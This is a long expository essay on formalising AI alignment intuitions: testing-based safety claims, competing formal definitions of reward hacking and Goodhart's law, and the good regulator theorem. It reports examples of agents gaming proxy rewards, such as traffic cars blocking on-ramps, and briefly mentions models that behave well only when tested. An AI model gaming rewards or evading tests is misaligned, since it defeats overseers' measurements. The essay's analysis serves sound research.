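# How an alignment intuition becomes a well-posed conjecture

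## What a conjecture has that an intuition lacks

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Most of this work is experimental. Researchers train a model, look for unwanted behaviour and try to remove it. A smaller, theoretical part makes general claims about AI systems, including systems more capable than any that researchers can test today. These claims tend to begin as intuitions, which are informal claims that people find plausible but nobody has yet made exact enough to prove or refute. Examples are "capable agents seek power" and "a good AI would let its operators switch it off". Two people can argue about the first for a long time before they notice that they mean different things by "capable" or "seek".

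Mathematicians have long dealt with this by rewriting the claim as a formal statement, a sentence in which every term has a definition and a quantifier ("for all", "there exists", "for most") governs every variable, so that the sentence is either true or false. A conjecture is a formal statement that someone believes and nobody has proved or refuted. According to the *conjecture* page of nLab, a wiki on higher mathematics, being a conjecture is a sociological aspect of a proposition, not a mathematical one. When someone proves a conjecture, it becomes a theorem, but the statement stays the same.

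A problem can even be labeled open because the people labeling it don't know it has been settled. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 1,642 open conjectures, run largely from Google DeepMind and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The maintainers froze 100 of the conjectures as a test set for AI systems. They have since reclassified 17 of the 100 as solved, three of them because someone had already settled the problem in the literature.

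### Well-posed statements

A conjecture is well-posed when every term is defined, every variable is quantified, the statement has a definite truth value, and one can describe an object that would refute it. (Jacques Hadamard used the phrase differently in 1902, for problems whose solution exists, is unique and varies continuously with the data.) In *Mathematical Problems*, Hilbert (1900) insisted that the hypotheses behind a problem be "exactly formulated".

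Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, so an even number that no two primes add up to would refute it. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, writes the conjecture out in a footnote with every quantifier explicit: for every k above 1 there are numbers p and q with sum 2k, such that no a and b, both above 1, have p or q as their product. The last clause is meant to make p and q prime, but it allows p to be 1, which is not a prime. If p may be negative, the formula becomes trivially true, that is, true for a reason unrelated to the idea behind it. The number 10 is the sum of 11 and −1, and any other even number is likewise the sum of a larger prime and a negative number. Adding "p, q > 1" fixes both faults. The mistake is harmless because every reader knows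 what Goldbach meant, but an alignment intuition has no agreed original statement to check the formula against.

Even experts often make such slips. *Formal Conjectures* has fixed 291 misformalizations, or formal statements that do not capture the intended claim, and nearly half came from errors such as a wrong quantifier, a wrong logical connective or a dropped hypothesis. One contributor defined a polynomial with "all coefficients odd" by requiring an odd coefficient at every position, including positions above the polynomial's highest power. The coefficients there are all zero, which is even, so no polynomial qualified. Reviewers with expertise in both Lean and the relevant mathematics check each entry, but a later audit of 100 statements still found at least 14 that were unfaithful to their sources, four of them unprovable as written. Formalization can also lead to corrections in the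 informal question, as when repeated attempts to formalize Paul Erdős's problem 978 led to extra hypotheses in the problem itself.

A conjecture can be true or false even if it can be neither proved nor disproved. *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of how many open conjectures about integer sequences language models can settle, notes that a conjecture may be independent of the axioms, meaning that neither it nor its negation can be proved from them. Hilbert was convinced that every definite problem can be settled, though he admitted that nobody had proved this. The first problem on his list, about the sizes of infinite sets, later turned out to be independent of the standard axioms.

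Mazur (2012), in *Is it plausible*, names analogies with things known to be true, computations, and proofs of special cases as some of the usual grounds for believing a conjecture. He adds that these methods may mislead mathematicians.

The clearest argument for requiring a conjecture to specify an object that would refute it comes from cryptography, where nearly all security claims rest on unproved assumptions. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, Moni Naor describes a cryptographer, Alice, who presents a new signature scheme and the assumption its security depends on. Her colleague Bob wonders whether that assumption amounts to anything more than "this scheme is secure". Naor argues that an assumption must come with a constructive way to show that it is false, and he grades assumptions by how much work it takes to check a refutation. "Factoring is hard" becomes the claim that,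 for a number N that is the product of two random n-bit primes, no algorithm running in time t finds the factors with probability above ε. This version specifies the size, time limit, distribution and success rate, and a sceptic can refute it by solving published challenges, whose solutions anyone can check by multiplying.

Naor also gives an assumption that he cannot fit into any of his grades. It states that for every program that outputs a certain pair of numbers, there is a second program that outputs the same pair along with the secret exponent linking them. This formalizes the idea that the first program must "know" the exponent. To refute the assumption, one would have to produce a program and show that no second program works for it, a difficulty Naor attributes to the order of the quantifiers. Every term in the assumption is defined, but if it is false, nobody has a practical way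 to find out.

### What is not a conjecture

A definition is neither true nor false, so no experiment or proof could refute "Call a model safe if it fails on none of its inputs", though it may be a poor choice of words. A theorem is a formal statement with a proof.

Research questions lack a conclusion. *Conjecturing* (2025), a paper on the step between an informal problem and a formal one, gives the example "What are the real roots of x² − 4x?" Without the answer, this question has hypotheses but nothing to prove. Adding "0 and 4" turns it into a claim. Many questions are much further from being claims. According to MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, some of Hilbert's famous problems were areas for investigation and not strictly problems. "How can people align a superhuman AI?" is also an area for investigation.

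A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and running it measures a particular system on a particular date. Each of the 100 frozen conjectures is true or false whatever any AI system does, while the score on the set was 0% in the first runs and can rise.

### A model that passes testing

The sentence "a model that passes testing is safe" can be made exact by defining its terms. A model is a rule that assigns an output to each of a million possible inputs. Some outputs count as failures, and a model is safe if it never produces one. A tester picks 1,000 inputs independently at random and runs the model on them. The model passes if none of the outputs is a failure.

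If a fraction p of the inputs lead to failure, a single test misses with probability 1 − p, and all 1,000 miss with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. For a model that fails on 100 of the million inputs, p is 0.0001 and the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 9.5%. For a model that fails on 1% of inputs, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Nobody disputes this arithmetic. What it implies for the original sentence depends on which of several versions one has in mind:

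- *Guarantee*: for every model and every sequence of 1,000 tests, if the model passes those tests, it is safe.
- *Detection*: for every model that fails on at least 10,000 of the million inputs, a random sequence of 1,000 tests catches it with probability above 99.99%.
- *Inference*: if someone draws a model from a pool P and it passes 1,000 random tests, it is safe with probability at least 99%.

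Guarantee is false, and one counterexample is a model that fails only on input 7, tested on a sequence that omits input 7. The calculation above proves Detection, so it is a theorem. Inference has no truth value until someone specifies the pool P. Suppose half the models in P are safe and half fail on 100 inputs each. Then 90.5% of the unsafe models pass, so a model that has passed is safe with probability 1/1.905, about 52%, and Inference is false. If the unsafe models instead fail on 10,000 inputs each, a model that has passed is safe with probability above 99.99%, and Inference is true.

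A developer deciding whether to release a model wants something like Inference, but a test report supports only Detection. Unless the tests cover every input, getting from Detection to Inference requires some claim about which models developers tend to produce. People who quote a pass rate as if it were a probability of safety are making such a claim without stating it.

These versions involved several choices that recur whenever somebody formalizes an intuition. The choice of objects determined much of what the versions claim before any quantifier appeared. The definition of a model assumes that users will send only inputs from the same million and that the model answers each one the same way every time. A model that can tell a test from real use, and behaves well only in the test, falls outside this definition, so Detection does not cover it.

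A conjecture also fixes the order of its quantifiers. The detection claim has the form "for every bad model, most test sequences catch it". Reversing the order gives "there is one test sequence that catches every bad model", which is false. For any 1,000 inputs a tester fixes in advance, some model passes on all of them and fails on 10,000 of the remaining 999,000. A developer who reuses one published test set, and perhaps trains against it, is relying on the false statement.

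Guarantee is a worst-case claim, which must hold for every object in a class, here every model and every test sequence. Inference is a typical-case claim, which need only hold for most objects drawn from a stated distribution, or on average over it. Detection is worst-case over models that fail on at least 1% of inputs and typical-case over tests. Such mixtures are normal, so it helps to ask which kind of claim is being made about each variable.

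A toy instance is a small, fully specified case of a general statement, chosen so that somebody can settle it. With ten inputs and three tests, there are 1,024 ways for a model to pass or fail and 1,000 possible test sequences, so a laptop can check every combination. A model that fails on a single input is caught by 271 of the 1,000 sequences, and this one case refutes the small counterpart of Guarantee. The 27.1% detection rate is specific to ten inputs, but the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, for k tests and a model that fails on a fraction p of inputs, also holds for a million. Hilbert thought that when a problem resists solution, the cause is usually a simpler problem that people have not yet completely solved, and he called the search for such easier cases one of the most important levers in mathematics.

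### Limits on computation

The remaining choice is the efficiency requirement, which limits the computation, or the length of the explanation, that some party in the statement may use. Without this limit, "some procedure can tell safe models from unsafe ones" is trivially true, because a tester can try every input. This is practical for 20-bit inputs, since there are only about a million of them. But there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible 100-bit inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about forty trillion years to try them all.

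Theorists usually count an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as n² or n³ for n bits. Trying all 2ⁿ inputs takes far more steps than that. Theorists also tend to replace the model with a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns one string of bits into another. This loses less than it might seem to, because any neural network that a digital computer runs on inputs of fixed size can be rewritten as a circuit.

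A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, and to coNP if every "no" does. "Does this circuit ever fail?" is in NP, because an input on which the circuit fails is evidence for "yes". "Is this circuit free of failures?" is in coNP, because the same input is evidence for "no". Claims that a system never does something therefore tend to be in coNP. A single bad input disproves such a claim, but nobody knows a kind of short evidence that works for every true one. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are different, which would mean that some true claims have no such evidence, but nobody has proved it.

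In these terms, the testing intuition becomes the conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can correctly determine, for every circuit, whether it ever fails. This is equivalent to P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in theoretical computer science (P is the class of yes-or-no questions that polynomial-time algorithms can answer).

A verifier is an algorithm that checks a claim with the help of supplied evidence. It is complete if it accepts whenever it should, and sound if it rejects, always or nearly always, when it should. The thousand random tests are a verifier that needs no evidence. For the claim "this model never fails", the verifier's completeness is perfect, because a safe model passes every test, but its soundness is poor, because it accepts the model with 100 failing inputs about 90.5% of the time. For the claim "this model fails on fewer than 1% of inputs", its soundness is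 good but its completeness is poor. It rejects nearly every model that it should, but it also rejects a model that fails on 0.5% of inputs 99.3% of the time. A conjecture can require the two properties at different strengths. The no-coincidence conjecture about circuits, for example, requires completeness in every case but soundness for only 99% of random circuits.

The same tests can also estimate an average. If the true failure rate is 1%, 1,000 random tests find ten failures on average, and the estimated rate is typically off by about 0.3 percentage points. Four times as many tests halve the error. Rare failures are harder to detect. If 100 inputs in a million fail, 1,000 tests will most likely find no failures, giving an estimate of zero, and a tester would need about 46,000 tests for a 99% chance of finding at least one.

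### Policies, rewards and returns

Many alignment intuitions concern agents that act over time. For these, theorists borrow the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system acts, receives a score and adjusts. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a reward function assigns a score to what happens. A policy's return is its expected total score, often discounted so that later rewards count for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds about 0.35.

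Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 point for each room it cleans and loses 5 for each vase it breaks. A careful policy cleans four rooms and breaks a vase one time in ten, for an average return of 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. A hasty policy cleans five rooms and breaks a vase four times in ten, for an average return of 5 − 2 = 3. If the designer forgets to include the vase penalty, the returns become 4 and 5, and training will favour the hasty policy.

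## Choosing the objects: three definitions of reward hacking

The cleaning robot with the missing vase penalty is a small example of reward hacking. The robot's designer trains it on a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the true one. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as the discovery of "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward". In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the course. The economist Charles Goodhart raised a similar worry in 1975 while discussing monetary policy. Later writers turned his remark into Goodhart's law, which holds that making a measure a target makes it a less reliable measure.

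*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) notes that none of those writers stated the law formally. A formal statement requires choosing the measure, the goal, the optimiser's options, and the standard by which a result counts as bad. Researchers have made different choices, and a proxy that is hackable under one definition can be harmless under another.

### Pairs of reward functions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they call the first formal definition. Its objects are two reward functions, an environment and a set of policies. Write J₁(π) for the proxy return of a policy π and J₂(π) for its true return. The two reward functions are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

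J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. For example, switching from the robot's careful policy to its hasty one raises the proxy return from 4 to 5 and lowers the true return from 3.5 to 3. If the set contains no such policies, the pair of reward functions is unhackable.

The definition depends only on whether such policies exist, not on whether training would ever move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues deliberately left training out because its course is poorly understood and an agent's behaviour can change suddenly.

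An unhackable pair of reward functions is uninteresting if the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order, or if one of them is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same return. Whether any other unhackable pairs exist depends on the set of policies.

Suppose policies a, b and c have true returns 3, 2 and 0 and proxy returns 3, 1 and 0. Both reward functions rank a first, b second and c last. If the agent must choose one of the three, any switch that raises the proxy return also raises the true return.

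Suppose the agent can now randomise, tossing a fair coin at the start and following a on heads and c on tails. Its expected return is the average of the two, 1.5 on both the proxy and the truth. Policy b earns 1 on the proxy and 2 on the truth, so switching from b to the coin toss raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, which makes the pair hackable. The rewards and the environment are the same as before, and only the set of policies has grown.

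The coin need not be fair. If it lands heads with probability λ, the mixture earns 3λ on both measures. For any λ between 1/3 and 2/3, this is more than b's proxy return and less than b's true return. The two measures agree on how b compares with the mixture for every λ only if b's proxy return is exactly 2. Once mixtures are available, the proxy must therefore get the relative sizes of the differences between returns right, as well as their order.

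Skalse and colleagues prove the general claim with the same trick. If two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable on the set of all policies, including those that toss a coin at the start and remember the result, then some policy is best on both measures and some policy is worst on both. We can mix these two, following the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Every other policy matches this mixture on the first measure at λ = α and on the second at λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one measure and lower on the other. In the three-policy example, b matches at 1/3 on the proxy and 2/3 on the truth, and the mixture halfway between them is the fair coin. Unhackability rules out such a pair, so α must equal β for every policy, which makes the two reward functions equivalent.

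The argument needs more work for stationary policies, which choose an action by looking only at the current state and so cannot remember a coin toss. In a hallway, an agent that tosses a coin once to pick a direction walks to one end, while a stationary policy that tosses at every step wanders back and forth. For these policies Skalse and colleagues use visit counts, the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. A policy's return is linear in its visit counts, because it is the sum of each count times the reward for that state and action. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, which means roughly that it contains some policy and every slight change to that policy's action probabilities. Those changes can move the visit counts a little in every available direction. Unless both returns rise fastest in the same direction, some small change in the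 counts raises one return and lowers the other.

The resulting theorem is that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, any unhackable pair of non-trivial reward functions is equivalent on any set of policies that contains an open set. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are close to optimal on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both of these sets contain open sets.

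### Finite sets of policies

With finitely many policies, however, a proxy that distinguishes between policies can be unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which gives it eight deterministic policies. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable on these eight policies, but it is not equivalent to the true reward because it scores cleaning only the kitchen the same as doing nothing. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together, while the true returns are 1 and 2.

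The first proxy also fails when robots can randomise. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and nothing else earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The first robot therefore scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues also state a general theorem that, for any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, every reward function has a non-trivial, non-equivalent partner with which it is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reports that the theorem is false as written, because it fails when all the visit counts lie on a single line. Two policies are enough to show this. If two reward functions each give the two policies different values, they either rank the policies the same way, which makes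 the functions equivalent, or in opposite ways, which makes them hackable. Requiring that the visit counts do not all lie on one line repairs the theorem, and Skalse and colleagues' wider conclusions still stand. The error is a common one, a missing hypothesis that a very small example exposes.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also applies the definition to pairs of transition models instead of pairs of reward functions. A transition model gives the probabilities of what each action leads to, so the two might be the real world and the simulator in which an agent trains. The definition is the same except that "exploitable" replaces "hackable". The theorem about open sets still holds, with a new proof, but the guarantee for finite sets fails, even with the repair. So a result that is true of errors in the reward can be false of errors in the simulator, although the two kinds of error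 seem much alike informally.

### What a hackable pair leaves out

Because nearly every proxy is hackable on a large set of policies, calling a particular proxy hackable tells us little about it. A proxy equal to the true reward multiplied by −1 gets the same label as one that is slightly off in a single state, and an inversion of a thousandth of a point counts as much as a disastrous one. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with low proxy returns and high true returns, which training does not favor. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

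They nonetheless conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The claim about hackability follows from the theorem, but the claim about safety follows only if "safely" means that no sequence of policies with rising proxy returns could lower the true return. Few engineered systems would meet that worst-case demand. The theorem does rule out writing a narrow reward function, for a task such as dishwashing, that is provably harmless to everything else people value however an agent optimises it.

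One repair is to ignore small disagreements. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two transition models ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the simulator's probability for any set of next states is off by at most 0.001. The paper's formula then rules out opposite rankings with both margins above 0.1 as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ, is at most about 10.6 steps. If the probabilities are off by up to 0.01, the limit falls to about 3.7 steps.

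### Hacking relative to a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) objects that a good definition should separate reasonable proxies from bad ones. Training an agent on the true reward multiplied by −1 will lower the true return, but nobody would call this reward hacking, because the training signal was never a plausible proxy. A definition also needs a threshold for how bad the result must be, since a chatbot that produces nonsense is an obvious case of hacking but a mediocre one is not.

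They meet both demands by adding one object, a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward function is a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if some policy that maximises the proxy return has a lower true return than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate under ordinary driving, but the autonomous cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which let the highway traffic move freely and left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

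Under this definition, the proxy is not hackable for the three policies, the opposite of the result under Skalse and colleagues' definition. If a, b and c are three possible actions and the base policy picks each a third of the time, the proxy and true returns have a correlation of 13/14, about 0.93. Action a maximises the proxy, and its true return of 3 is higher than the base policy's average of 5/3. The fair coin between a and c doesn't affect the result because it does not maximise the proxy.

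In the other direction, hacking in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues nearly always implies a hackable pair of reward functions, because the base policy and the proxy-maximising policy are the two policies that Skalse's definition requires. The exception is when the two policies tie on the proxy.

Whether maximising the proxy counts as hacking now depends on the base policy. If the true returns of a, b and c stay at 3, 2 and 0 and their proxy returns are 2, 3 and 0, maximising the proxy means choosing b. A base policy that picks evenly has a true return of 1.67, so choosing b, with a true return of 2, is an improvement. If the base policy instead picks a 70% of the time, b 10% and c 20%, the correlation is still about 0.83, but the base policy's true return is 2.3 and choosing b counts as hacking. With the same two reward functions, a designer who starts from a poor base policy will therefore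 find fewer cases of hacking than one who starts from a good one.

The payoff of the definition is a theorem that limits the damage. Let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy reward under the base policy. For any policy that takes only actions the base policy sometimes takes, in states it sometimes reaches,

(gain in true return)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy return)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

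Both gains are relative to the base policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. In the three-action example, the policy that always picks a has χ² = 2. The theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 1.09, and the actual gain is 1.33. If a policy always takes an action that the base policy takes once in a thousand times, χ² is 999, and the guarantee is usually worthless.

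This suggests training on the proxy with a penalty for a large χ². Developers already use a similar penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they fit a reward model to people's judgements and then train a language model to score well on it. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the base policy's. If the new policy always takes the action that the base policy takes once in a thousand times, the KL divergence is only 6.9.

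Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition and their penalty in five simulated settings: traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing, RLHF and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. In each, the proxy reward correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and training on the proxy without a penalty pushed the true return below that of the base policy. In the insulin setting, the true return (in thousands) was −72.6 for the base policy and −599 after training on the proxy without a penalty. With the χ² penalty on visited states and actions it was −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. In the pandemic setting, no penalty came close to matching training on the true reward, which scored −2.65. The best penalised policy scored −10.24, and the base policy scored −12.26. These results use the best penalty strength that the researchers tried, which a designer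 who cannot see the true reward would have to estimate. In the RLHF setting, the "true" reward came from a larger reward model, not from human judgement.

The insulin setting also shows why Laidlaw and colleagues compare states visited as well as actions taken. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each moment takes almost the same actions, but over time it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

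The later paper *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the correlation requirement but trains a policy against the whole set of rewards that satisfy it, so the resulting requirement covers many proxies instead of one.

### The tails of the error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask when the KL penalty is enough. They write the proxy reward of an output as U = V + X, where V is its true utility and X is the error, and consider how these quantities are distributed over the base model's outputs. Their answer depends on the tail of the error, that is, how fast the probability of an error above x shrinks as x grows. The error is heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

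Suppose the base model's errors have a heavy tail, with an error exceeding x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1. If the model is changed so that errors above 1,000 occur 1% of the time instead of once in a billion, the average reward rises by at least about 10, since 1% of 1,000 is 10, and the KL divergence from the base model is about 0.15. If instead errors above a million are made to occur once in 100,000 times, the average reward again rises by at least about 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. By going further into the tail, a policy can reach any average reward with a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. With a light tail, where an error exceeds x with probability e^(−x), the same two changes give divergences of about 9.9 and 10.0, so going further out doesn't reduce the divergence.

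Nearly all the outputs are the same as before, so the true utility barely changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true utility is light-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the base model, but no more true utility than the base model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If both are light-tailed, the error is independent of the utility, and the utility has no upper limit, then the best policy's true utility grows without bound as the KL penalty shrinks.

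A policy that is catastrophic in Kwa and colleagues' sense would not be hacking for Laidlaw and colleagues, whose definition requires the true return to fall below that of the base policy. Nor would the step from the base model to such a policy be an inversion in Skalse's sense if the true utility stays exactly level. The three-policy example cannot be catastrophic in Kwa's sense, because three outcomes have no tail. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They too find that the tail of the discrepancy determines which one holds. In the remaining case, the goal has a heavier tail than the error, and optimising the measure continues to help. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this case benign.

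The reassuring result about light-tailed errors depends on the error being independent of the true utility. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true utility has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true utility lies between −1 and 1, and is 0 otherwise. Nearly all outputs with a very high proxy score then have ordinary true utility and a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the average true utility of these outputs, but a direct calculation gives 1, because their true utility concentrates near the top of the range from −1 to 1. The counterexample still holds, since with independence the average would go to infinity. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* sets out to formalise the law without assuming independence.

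To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 responses from a chat model, and the scores mostly looked normally distributed, hence light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in reward, which is very little for that much divergence. This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, which are small by current standards. It is weaker evidence about reward models in general, because the search covered a tiny share of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Leo Gao and colleagues had earlier found that optimising against small reward models eventually lowers true utility, which should not happen if errors are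 light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent.

### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled on one definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls Skalse's definition canonical but applies it to only two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired proxy. On these two policies, the repaired proxy and the true reward can be unhackable without being equivalent over all policies. This restriction in effect brings Skalse's definition close to that of Laidlaw and colleagues, because the proxy's optimal policy is compared only with a reference policy.

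*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes hacking as optimisation that shifts probability towards outputs that maximise the proxy and degrade the true objective. It credits Skalse and colleagues with a formalisation in which optimising the proxy strictly decreases true performance. That matches Skalse and colleagues' informal description of the problem, but their formal definition requires only that there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders.

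*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) says hacking occurs in a state when some action there has a proxy reward much greater than its true reward. It writes "much greater" as ≫ without giving a threshold, so the definition is not yet well-posed. Whatever the threshold, adding a large enough constant to the proxy reward everywhere would count as hacking, even though in a process that never ends this raises every policy's return by the same amount and so leaves comparisons between policies unchanged. In the three-policy example, the proxy never exceeds the true reward, so there is no hacking under this definition, although the pair is hackable under Skalse's.

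Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, borrow from the economics of contracts to model work that has many dimensions of quality and an evaluation that covers only some of them. From five axioms they derive that an optimised agent will put too little effort into the dimensions that the evaluation misses. Because this claim concerns how the agent divides its effort, it can hold even when overall performance improves.

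Two other papers from 2026 consider how bad the outcome gets. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* counts the bits of information about the true reward that go into the proxy. It argues that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy will cause a catastrophe unless that number is astronomical. But under a mild condition, for any number of bits, some proxy lets a sufficiently constrained agent improve on the present state of affairs. The agent's capability is now one of the objects, and Goodhart's law holds for strong agents but not for some weak ones.

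Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, replace the base policy with a world in which nobody deploys the agent, and call the return in that world the baseline value. A second reference point, the orthogonal value, is the expected return of a random course of events unrelated to what people want. For η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if it has fallen at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. In their example on a 48-by-48 grid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic. A robot that knocks over a vase lowers the return only a little, so it is η-catastrophic only for a tiny η.

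Defining the orthogonal value requires choosing a probability distribution over courses of events, and Marklund and colleagues choose the one that the shortest computer program can describe. They illustrate this with Minecraft, a game in which players build structures out of blocks. Twelve characters of Python are enough to make every arrangement of a billion blocks equally likely, and hardly any of these arrangements contains a building that anyone would want. Twelve characters are probably too few to describe a good city. But one could design a programming language in which the best possible city has the shortest description, and the orthogonal value would then be excellent. Marklund and colleagues dismiss such languages as pathological, and they leave open whether there is a fundamental reason why the simplest distributions in ordinary languages are bad.

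## Quantifiers: when must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

Much of the disagreement over reward hacking came from the choice of objects, but the intuition that a capable agent must have a model of its world is difficult more because of its quantifiers. People have disputed this intuition for decades. A 1970 paper by two cyberneticists stated it in the title, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. The theorems on the subject differ in what the agent must succeed at, and those that require more success allow a stronger conclusion.

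### One agent for every environment

Suppose a treasure lies behind one of two doors. The claim "for every environment there is an agent that finds the treasure" is true, because one agent can always open the left door and another can always open the right, and neither needs to know anything. The claim "there is an agent that finds the treasure in every environment" is false if the agent has no evidence of where the treasure is. If a sign shows where it is, an agent that follows the sign succeeds in both environments, and anyone who sees which door this agent opens learns where the treasure was.

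Widening the set of goals has a similar effect. Suppose ten objects lie behind ten doors, one behind each. If an agent always fetches the key on its first attempt, an observer learns which door hides the key, but 362,880 of the 3,628,800 possible arrangements remain. If the agent can fetch any requested object on its first attempt, the observer can learn the whole arrangement by asking for nine of them. The agent's responses then amount to a map, which the observer can obtain without looking inside the agent. However, fewer agents can do this, so a theorem about them is less general.

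To be worth proving, the claim that a capable agent contains a model of its world must be that a single procedure turns the behaviour of any capable agent, in any environment, into an accurate model of that environment. If the procedure could differ between environments, the claim would be trivially true, because each procedure could ignore the agent and print the correct model of its environment. A single procedure cannot do this for every environment, so what it outputs about a particular one must come from the agent.

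### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a system whose state is random, a regulator that responds to the state, and an outcome that depends on both. For a thermostat, the state is the weather, the response is the heating level, and the outcome is the room temperature. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and is zero when the outcome is always the same.

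A regulator is not optimal if it sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes, because it can always lower the entropy by shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more likely overall. In an example from *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), there are three equally likely states, and in one of them the regulator tosses a coin between two outcomes. One outcome has probability 5/6 and the other 1/6, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always picks the response that leads to the more common outcome, the entropy falls to zero.

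An optimal regulator may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity, and removing it costs nothing. Their theorem, with its quantifiers, is:

- *Good regulator*: for every system and every rule that determines the outcome, if a regulator is optimal and has no unnecessary randomness, its response is a function of the system's state.

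Conant and Ashby call this function a model, which is a very weak sense of the word. Suppose a room stays at 20°C whenever the window is closed, whatever the weather. A regulator that always keeps the window closed is optimal, and its response is a constant function of the weather. It therefore counts as a model of the weather although it carries no information about it. The word "good" is weak too, since a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F also achieves minimal entropy. Conant and Ashby recognized part of the problem, remarking that one could make practically any assertion true, including their own title, by adjusting the definitions.

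Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the proof also lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a regulator that merely copies the state counts as a model of it. He repairs the theorem by giving the regulator its information in two rounds. It first observes some data about the system and decides what to store. It then learns which "game" it is playing (the choice it faces and the payoffs) and must act using only what it has stored.

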